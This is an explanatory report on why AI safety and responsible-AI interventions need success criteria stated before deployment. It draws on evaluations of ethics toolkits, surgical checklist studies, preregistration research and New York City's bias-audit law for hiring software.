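# Stating success criteria for AI safety interventions before they are deployed

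## What it means to state success before deployment

An AI safety intervention is a tool, rule, test or safeguard meant to make the development or use of artificial intelligence safer or fairer. Examples include ethics checklists, bias audits, laws that require developers to publish safety information, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A success criterion is a stated outcome, with a measure, a threshold and a date, that determines whether the intervention worked. Medical researchers commonly register such a criterion before a trial begins, but people who introduce AI safety interventions often do not state one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, there is limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice, and a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how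 much current practices reduce risk.

### A checklist that 95% of teams completed

Suppose a company has forty product teams that build software banks use to score loan applicants. Its managers worry that the software rejects people who would have repaid, so they require every team to complete a twenty-question ethics checklist before launching a product. A year later, they announce that 95% of the teams completed it.

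That figure doesn't measure any effect on the applicants. It would be the same whether all thirty-eight teams had found and repaired a flaw or had just ticked the boxes on the afternoon before launch. A completed checklist is an output, which is something an intervention directly produces. An outcome is the change the intervention is meant to bring about, in this case fewer wrongful refusals. CYFAR's *Components of a Logic Model*, a guide from a US program for children and families at risk, ties outputs to the question "how many?" and outcomes to the question "what difference did it make?"

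The managers presumably had some idea of how answering questions would lead to fairer lending. Written out, that idea is a theory of change, a chain from an intervention's resources and activities through outputs to outcomes, with the assumption behind each link. Here, staff write the questions, teams answer them, some teams discover that their model makes too many errors, those teams fix the model, and the banks refuse fewer good applicants. Any of these steps can fail. A team may lack the data to check its errors, a manager may refuse to delay a launch, or a bank may override the score. The 95% figure shows that teams answered the questions, but it doesn't test any later step. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that building the chain at the start makes designers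 more realistic about what an intervention can achieve and shows them which data to collect at each stage.

Suppose the managers now measure complaints from refused applicants instead of completion, and find that complaints have fallen by a third. The problem is construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it stands for. Most people whom a bank wrongly refuses never learn of the mistake, and complaints also fall when a bank makes its complaint form harder to find. A better measure would be the share of refusals that independent reviewers judge to be wrong in a random sample.

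Suppose the reviewers find that the wrongful share of refusals fell from 6% to 4% over the year. The checklist may not explain the whole drop, because the banks may also have bought better credit records that year. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention, and evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group. The company could have started twenty teams with the checklist and had the other twenty wait a year. If the share had fallen from 6% to 4% in the first group and from 6% to 4.5% in the second, the estimated effect of the checklist would have been half a percentage point. If the second group's share had instead risen to 7%, the estimate would have been three points. The company can't make this comparison because it gave the checklist to all forty teams on the same day. Asking for volunteers would have helped little, since the teams that volunteer for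 an ethics checklist are probably the careful ones. Lane warns of the same self-selection among firms that adopt voluntary standards.

Program evaluation is the systematic study of whether a policy or program caused its intended outcomes, and its central term is effectiveness. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, define effectiveness as the extent to which one can establish a causal relationship between an intervention and a desired outcome in a given context. They distinguish it from usability, which is how easily particular groups can use the tool. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, defines effectiveness more loosely in *Program Evaluation* (2021) as the extent to which a program is achieving its intended goals. A program could meet the GAO definition by luck if conditions were already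 improving, so the causal definition is the better one to use.

Surgery provides a real example similar to that of the invented company. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist found that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of operations and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario's health ministry then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they soon reported compliance of 98% or more. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that chance could explain.

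It is unclear why so little changed. Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have used the checklists poorly, and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Their study also had no comparison group. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues that had one. Surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms with the checklist, while non-surgical patients showed no such improvement, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was introduced as part of a national safety program, so it may not account for the whole fall. Compliance was high in both studies, but only the Scottish one found a clear fall in deaths, so compliance alone could not have predicted the outcome.

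### The parts of a usable criterion

Before the first team opened the checklist, the lending company could have written down seven things.

| Part | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Banks refuse fewer applicants who would have repaid |
| Measure | Share of refusals that reviewers judge wrongful, in random samples of 10,000 from each group of teams |
| Baseline | 6%, from the year before the checklist |
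| Threshold | At least one percentage point lower in the twenty teams with the checklist than in twenty that a random draw assigns to wait |
| Date | Twelve months after the first teams begin |
| Judge | An outside evaluator who does not answer to the product managers |
| Consequence of failure | The company publishes the result and withdraws or redesigns the checklist |

The baseline and the comparison group are hard to add later, which is a practical reason to state criteria early even if honesty is not a concern. Lane therefore advises evaluators to begin collecting data before the intervention starts, and also recommends leaving the evaluation to outsiders who have experience assessing real policies. GAO lists independence from undue stakeholder influence among its marks of a sound evaluation.

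The required sample size depends on the threshold, so it can't be calculated from a criterion like "a meaningful reduction." With 1,000 refusals from each group, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the effect the company hopes to find. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls to about a third of a point, but someone has to pay for reviewing 20,000 files. The true uncertainty is larger than these figures because refusals from the same team tend to resemble each other.

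### What an advance statement prevents

Researchers have a formal version of this practice called preregistration, in which they publish a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they know the results. According to Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, its key features are that researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan where others can find it, and then report every analysis they planned.

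The most familiar abuse that advance criteria guard against is choosing the measure after seeing the data. In the Ontario study of surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues made death the primary outcome but tabulated more than twenty outcomes in all. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell significantly, from 1.94% to 1.78%, while deep venous thrombosis rose significantly, from 0.03% to 0.07%. Someone choosing the measure afterwards could have cited the first result to claim that checklists work, or the second to claim that they cause blood clots.

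Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 later trials had all declared a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which researchers agree in advance to judge a trial, and only 2 (8%) reported a benefit. Other changes between the two periods could account for some of this difference, and Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998. Stronger evidence comes from 12 of the later trials, which found a significant improvement on some other cardiovascular measure that researchers might have presented as the main result had they been free to do so.

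*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a system of gates that block or allow AI deployments, and a preregistered test of whether the gates work. The test is fixed first because people who adjust the thresholds after seeing outcomes can make the gates look more effective than they are. A strict gate blocks safe products and a lax one lets risky products through, so almost any result can look acceptable to someone who decides afterwards which error matters more.

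Stating the outcome in advance also keeps people from mistaking activity for success. If the lending company had committed to judging its success by wrongful refusals, its managers could still have announced the 95%, but readers would have known that the figure for wrongful refusals was missing.

AI researchers have unusual freedom to make choices after seeing their results, because experiments are so easy to rerun. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, since someone who tried fifteen may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. In March 2026 the team registered its datasets, exclusion rules and thresholds for language models that did not yet exist, and later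 ran the tests on six of them. AI research venues do not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

Registration does not guarantee any of this. Bakker and colleagues scored 106 preregistrations on how far they closed off 29 opportunities for making choices afterwards. A detailed form with instructions did better than a loose one, but neither closed off all 29, and two people reading the same document agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. Researchers also change registered plans. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a significant proportion of trials on the US registry altered their primary outcome after the listed start or completion date, and that such changes are associated with statistically significant results. But some deviations are improvements, and *The case for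 formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty plan. Whether a change is good or bad, a dated record lets outsiders see it and ask for the reason.

### Pass marks, success criteria and analysis plans

People use "criterion" for statements that answer different questions. One kind of criterion is a pass mark for a model. For example, the lending company might refuse to launch any model that wrongly rejects more than 5% of the good applicants in a test file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds in roughly this sense, as limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger some action when a system exceeds them.

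A success criterion applies to the intervention, which may itself be a pass mark for models. If every model meets the 5% rule but the banks still refuse as many good applicants as before, the rule has failed.

An analysis plan applies to a study. It fixes the data, the exclusions and the statistical methods, and researchers can write a complete one without deciding what result would be good enough. If a study of the checklist's effect then finds a fall of 0.3 percentage points, the company can still call that a success or a failure. Protocols for AI evaluations mostly concern plans of this kind. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, asks evaluators to state success criteria before they register a plan, but at the technical level these criteria cover metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates, which show whether the evaluation measured its target well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026)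 includes a check on whether developers publicly registered an evaluation's scope and intended claims before building it. An evaluation can meet both requirements even if the safeguard it examines has no effect.

### Why criteria may be missing

Four explanations are worth testing against the cases. First, the concepts may be contested. Berman and colleagues note that measures for many responsible-AI goals do not exist or are hard to build, because people disagree about how to quantify ideas such as fairness. Second, cost may deter people. A full evaluation takes money and time, and randomised trials can be extremely expensive, though Lane adds that studies using existing data can be cheap. Third, incentives may discourage developers, because a developer racing less cautious competitors gains little from publishing a standard that it might visibly fail. Fourth, the harm may be too rare for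 an evaluation to measure the effect precisely. Even with more than 200,000 operations, the Ontario data were consistent with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more.

The eight cases are a deliberately varied selection, not a random sample. They range from ethics toolkits whose effects nobody tested to capability thresholds (levels of AI ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or act differently) that a company set in advance and then revised. Each case has a public record that can be used to check what people stated and what they later measured.

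## Ethics checklists and toolkits

Companies, universities and civil society groups have published hundreds of tools to help people build AI responsibly. Some are checklists, such as Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. Others are guides for group discussion. In Consequence Scanning, a product team discusses how its product might affect society, and Judgment Call is a scenario game for designers. With documentation templates such as Datasheets for Datasets, a dataset's creators record how they collected it and what it is suited to. Fairness software such as AI Fairness 360 tests datasets and models for bias and provides methods for reducing it.

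Berman and colleagues place ethics checklists and toolkits between ethical principles, which are too abstract to apply directly, and mathematical fairness metrics, which require technical expertise. The tools' makers want to change the norms, decisions and daily habits of AI developers so that their systems do less to create or worsen inequality. For instance, a dataset template may aim to make data harder to misuse and its creators more accountable. Such an aim doesn't include a measure, threshold or date for the intended change.

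### What evaluators tested

To find out how people evaluate these tools, Berman and colleagues collected 243 of them in late 2022 from earlier reviews and a keyword search of a computing research archive. They removed 98, including 35 mathematical methods that practitioners couldn't use directly, 17 high-level frameworks, and seven tools that had disappeared or required a commercial licence. Of the remaining 145, they picked 27 that varied in type, maker, stage of development and evidence of adoption. Fifteen came from industry, and ten were software toolkits. The team read 37 publications about the 27 tools. One researcher extracted the passages on evaluation, two sorted them into codes and themes, and all three discussed the final themes.

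Most evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability, not effectiveness. Nine publications reported workshops, seven gave worked examples, and seven surveyed participants after a session. The tally of methods includes no randomised trial or comparison of teams with and without a tool.

Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and what they said about it doesn't show that anyone went on to build a fairer system. Two reported "initial effectiveness", one from using a teaching aid called Value Cards in a classroom and the other from pilot workshops with a guide to evaluating models. A third asserted that the societal impact of Judgment Call came from its effectiveness in helping people explore ethical considerations. The fourth pointed out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

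In a typical session, one person worked alone with the software on a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994 or data on criminal reoffending. Some evaluators recruited participants only from their own company, and others used computer science students. In one study, participants played their team's decision-maker and received a notebook of analysis supposedly written by a teammate. That setup leaves out the colleagues who might disagree and the manager who might refuse to delay a launch. Berman and colleagues note that someone may find a template easy to complete in a test but fail to get a manager's support for spending time on it.

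Good usability can even work against a tool's purpose. Several makers wanted their tools to fit into existing workflows, in one case with little or no coding, but such tools are needed because existing ways of working don't produce responsible AI on their own. According to one publication that compared an automated tool with an interactive one, automation saved effort but might leave users understanding less. Poor usability is better evidence of whether a tool works, because a tool that people misread is unlikely to improve their decisions. In a study of Interactive Model Cards, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did from the tool alone.

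Because Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, their counts don't estimate how common each practice is across the field. They also read only public documents in English, so they would have missed any tests that companies kept private.

### What other reviews found

A year later, in a larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 226 tools from 1,313 papers and the contents of five earlier reviews. They found evidence of any validation for 82 of the tools (36.3%). That leaves 144 without such evidence, although the paper prints 151, which doesn't fit its own total.

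The 36.3% is the share of tools that Kuehnert and colleagues counted as validated, meaning that a tool's makers had tested its code, run a pilot or worked through a hypothetical case. A tool could meet that standard without being shown to work. Model cards, short documents describing an AI model, met it because of two hypothetical case studies. The review may also have missed some evidence, because it relied on each tool's own documentation and did not count tests that outsiders ran later. Its results are consistent with those of Berman and colleagues, but it can't confirm their finding about usability because it combined usability and effectiveness in one category.

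Governments and international bodies publish such tools too. In *Risky Analysis*, a survey for the US research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) found that these tools too often lack quality assessment and warned that they can create false confidence. If so, an untested tool could do harm even when a team uses it sincerely, because the team may stop looking for problems once it has completed the checklist. Kuehnert and colleagues share the worry and cite research in which developers relied too heavily on software for explaining models.

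### Why outcomes go unmeasured

Money and time are the most obvious obstacles to evaluating these tools. The people who evaluate a tool often built it, and few have the staff to follow many teams at several companies for a year. Conventional trials are also designed for a fixed intervention, but developers may update a software toolkit several times before a trial ends.

Publication norms favour usability experiments over more demanding studies. Berman and colleagues draw on Olsen, a user-interface researcher, who described a "usability trap" in which researchers feel they must run a usability experiment to get published, even when it suits the system poorly. Olsen was writing about interface research in general, so applying the point to ethics tools is an analogy, though many of these tools are presented at the same conferences.

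Disagreement about values makes it harder to settle on a measure. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024), a review, lists five reasons why guidelines fail to change what developers do, including that success metrics are hard to make usable and that values are hard to reconcile. A bank, for example, could try to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or to refuse the same share of those in each group who would have repaid. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a change that brings the bank closer to one goal can take it further from the other. This helps explain why the field has no shared measure of fairness, but the makers of a particular tool can still state their definition and test against it.

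Companies also control access to the teams that use these tools. Berman and colleagues attribute the mock scenarios and single-workplace samples partly to the difficulty of observing practitioners at work. A company has little reason to let outsiders in if they might report that its ethics program changed nothing. Berman and colleagues also cite earlier research that found firms can use algorithmic impact assessments, which are meant to expose risks, to serve their own interests.

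All four explanations are plausible, but neither set of reviewers asked toolmakers why they had not measured outcomes, so it is hard to say which matters most. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest another possibility, that experts who consult widely while building a tool may see no need to validate it.

### A checklist with measured outcomes

Researchers have measured what happened to patients after surgical teams adopted a checklist, even though hospitals are also busy, varied and hard to study. Staff go through the World Health Organization's list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and check that antibiotics have been given on time.

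In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Their primary endpoint was any major complication, including death, in hospital within 30 days after surgery. They chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in complications. Each hospital had a full-time data collector with no clinical duties, and aimed to follow 500 consecutive patients before introducing the checklist and 500 afterwards.

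Urbach and colleagues studied what happened when Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists under pressure from the health ministry. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before adoption with one starting three months after it.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Eight pilot hospitals in eight countries | 101 hospitals in one province |
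| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Introduction | Local leader, staff training, visits from the lead researchers | Public reporting of compliance, no required team training |
| Outcome data | Data collectors and clinical teams | Administrative health records |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

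Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three earlier before-and-after studies in which the risk of death fell by 43%, about twice the largest reduction consistent with the Ontario data.

Differences between the patients explain part of the gap. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery and a fifth were eye operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either (1.71% to 1.58%), or among its emergency cases (4.51% to 4.12%). A country's wealth also matters. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, while deaths at the other four fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. The two studies' results on deaths therefore conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. Their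 results on complications still conflict, because the rate at the high-income hospitals fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

Some of that conflict may come from the records, which are much more likely to miss complications than deaths. Ontario's data showed surgical wound infections after 0.61% of procedures, compared with 6.2% of patients at the start of the 2009 study. Easier operations account for some of the difference, but Urbach and colleagues concede that administrative data capture complications less well than chart review and may have hidden a change.

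Another possibility is that Ontario's staff used the checklist badly. The hospitals reported their own compliance, and The Hospitalist published remarks by Leape, a Harvard public health researcher who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At the Dutch hospital where staff often left the list unfinished, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters for patients whose list was complete and did not fall for the rest. This difference may not be entirely due to careful use, because staff may skip items more often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues suspect that such selection explains much of the bad result for incomplete checklists.

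The 2009 study may instead have overstated the benefit, because people often perform better when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to their result, but staff knew about the project whether or not anyone was watching. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked barely changed (94.1% before the checklist and 94.2% after). Better teamwork, extra attention or luck could have caused that. Another hospital would have failed a test of full compliance, because it never carried out all six steps for a single patient in either period, but its complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% as the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%.

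Selective publication could have made the early evidence look better than it was. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had written its own paper and journals had preferred positive results, readers would have seen mostly successes. A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, includes a US program whose overall wound infection rate fell only from 3.13% to 2.96%. Infections after colorectal surgery halved in the same program, so a report on colorectal patients alone would have made the program look much more effective.

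### What each design can show

The 2009 study is good evidence that patients did better when a supportive hospital introduced the checklist together with training and feedback on its weak points. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist alone. The researchers kept the study to less than a year so that slow improvements in surgery would have little time to affect the result, but they had no comparison group to confirm this.

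The Ontario study is better evidence of what a government can expect from requiring a checklist, because it covered nearly every hospital in the province that performs surgery, including those with little enthusiasm for the checklist. It can't show how much a well-run checklist would help, and other changes in care could also have affected its result. Urbach and colleagues argue that such changes probably did not hide a large benefit, since surgical outcomes tend to improve over time and a before-and-after comparison would include that improvement in the checklist's apparent benefit.

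Random assignment would have helped both studies. Haynes and colleagues decided against randomising individual operating rooms because staff would carry the new habits from room to room. Urbach and colleagues note that researchers can randomise whole hospitals instead, and that as of 2014 nobody had shown a benefit in a randomised trial. Ontario's hospitals adopted their checklists at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the ministry had chosen the order by lot, the late adopters would have been a comparison group for the early ones, and the province was already collecting the outcome data.

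### How to test an AI toolkit

AI companies could stagger a toolkit across teams in the same way, but most would first have to decide what to count. Hospitals routinely record deaths, but few companies keep comparable records of unfair decisions. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a theory of change. For a dataset template, they assume that creators record the relevant characteristics of their data and that practitioners read this record before choosing a dataset. If both happen, practitioners should use datasets only for suitable tasks. An evaluator could check each step separately. If practitioners weren't reading the records, improving the template alone wouldn't help.

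Berman and colleagues also describe a trade-off between control and realism. An evaluator could randomly give the template to half the participants in a laboratory task, which would isolate its effect but reveal little about ordinary work. Following teams at several companies would be more realistic, but differences in management and culture could account for the results. They advise evaluators to make narrower claims, such as that a tool works in a particular kind of company, and to study whole teams instead of individuals. Where evaluators can't control for workplace culture, they can at least record which conditions accompany successful use. Berman and colleagues also want the people whom AI systems affect to help decide what counts as effective.

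No single team can do all of this, so Berman and colleagues look to education research for an example of a shared institution. The research arm of the US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evaluations of curricula and other teaching programs against common standards and publishes the results for teachers and policymakers. Education researchers have developed ways to run experiments in schools even though pupils change classes and teachers go on strike. Berman and colleagues found no central repository for evaluations of responsible-AI tools. They suggest that the field could build one and could also preregister its studies on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform.

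The comparison with education has limits. A clearinghouse can only assess existing studies, and one for AI ethics tools would have few to review at first. Education also has a longer history of public oversight, whereas few AI practitioners need formal accreditation. Critics of education research warn that a narrow focus on learning outcomes can reward test-taking skill, which would be a failure of construct validity. Judging an AI toolkit on one fairness metric could create the same problem.

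### Does early evaluation suppress useful tools?

Berman and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a narrow focus on evaluation can suppress innovation. Small trials often miss real effects. With 1,000 refusals from each group, the lending company's trial would detect a one-point improvement only about one time in six. Managers who dropped every checklist that failed such a test would discard many that worked. Toolmakers might also avoid ambitious goals and choose the ones that are easiest to measure.

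They reply that evidence of effectiveness would give toolmakers a stronger argument for adoption, so more evaluation could increase the tools' influence. Kuehnert and colleagues accept the same risk and still recommend validation, because responsible-AI principles rarely change practice. The reply is persuasive for a mature tool that works, but it offers little to the maker of a promising early version that would fail a small trial. Other research that Berman and colleagues discuss offers a better answer for that case, which is to match the test to the claim. An early sketch doesn't need the same evaluation as a working prototype, and a usability study is a reasonable first step if nobody presents it as proof of impact.

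The demand for outcome evidence should be strongest just before an organisation makes a tool compulsory. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide surgical checklist program within weeks of the 2009 study, and by 2014 almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it. Hospitals that adopted it could no longer serve in a comparison group.

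## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

In 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 began requiring bias audits for employers that use certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate such audits for commercial algorithms. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, calls the law an effort to combat discrimination in hiring.

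### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

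The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, to remote jobs attached to one, and to employment agencies in the city. The law covers hiring and promotion, from early screening to the final choice, but not software that only searches for people who have not yet applied. Employers must arrange an audit, even though most rent their tools from vendors.

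Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says that a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that ranks applicants by a résumé scorer alone therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same résumé scorer 40% of the weight and an interview 60% doesn't. Applicants can't see those weights, and as Wright and colleagues point out, the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

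### The impact ratio and the missing threshold

Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. A ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer broke discrimination law.

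For tools that score every candidate instead of selecting a few, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The city's rule gives the example of an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women overall have a ratio of 0.82, which looks acceptable, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because only 3 of the 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men.

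Local Law 144 sets no ratio that a tool must reach, and the department's guidance confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break another. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can be liable if its AI tool has a discriminatory impact, unless it shows that the tool is job related and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the business need.

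The law also has no success criterion of its own. The city chose a measure for individual tools, but neither the law nor the rule specifies a baseline, a target for hiring in the city, or a date for reviewing whether discrimination has fallen. The Council passed the law in November 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023, so the city had almost twenty months to collect a baseline.

### Did employers comply?

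Few employers have posted audits. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for employers that mainly fill jobs that require fewer credentials.

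The number of employers that broke the law can't be determined from these figures. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

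Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, did a much longer search, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of position. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between the two percentages overstates the lawbreaking, because some of that software doesn't score applicants and some of those companies may not hire in New York City.

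The audits that employers did post are better evidence, because an employer that posts one has usually accepted that the law applies. Employers must state when they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. Audits are also supposed to be annual, but the team found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Neither figure is an exact rate of violation, because vendors, which have no duties under the law, posted some of the reports, and an employer that stopped using its tool would not need a new audit. Still, the figures suggest that many employers met the law's requirements only in part.

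### How the city enforced the law

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

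When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation, and they describe the number of real complaints as extremely low. Even if the helpline worked, so few complaints would be weak evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software scored the application.

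The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

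The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. The review also covered an unusually favourable group. Timko and Schmidt note that the department took the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU publications, which had listed them because they had posted audits. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

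The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The changes include better routing of complaints, checks that audits are renewed each year, and demonstrations of the tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had identified. Without that study and process, the department will still have trouble finding employers that post nothing.

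The department's capacity has since grown. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The department's priorities include automated decisions, pricing, and subscriptions.

The duties on employers have not changed. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the same yearly audit, published summary and notice in August. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them, but it doesn't extend to private employers. Businesses also have reasons to want criteria in advance. At an October 2026 Council hearing on a package of further AI bills,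 the US Chamber of Commerce objected that several of them would require compliance with standards that nobody had yet defined (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

### Were the audits sound?

An employer can follow every rule and still publish a misleading audit. Missing demographic data was the most common weakness that Gerchick and colleagues found. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool assessed. In several audits, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, and forbids them to infer the missing details with software.

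Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the true ratio could be from the published one by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and keeping the other group's rate fixed. If the group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

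| The 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 45 ÷ 100 = 45.0% | 0.90 |
| All women, all selected | 65 ÷ 120 = 54.2% | 1.08 |
| All women, none selected | 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% | 0.75 |

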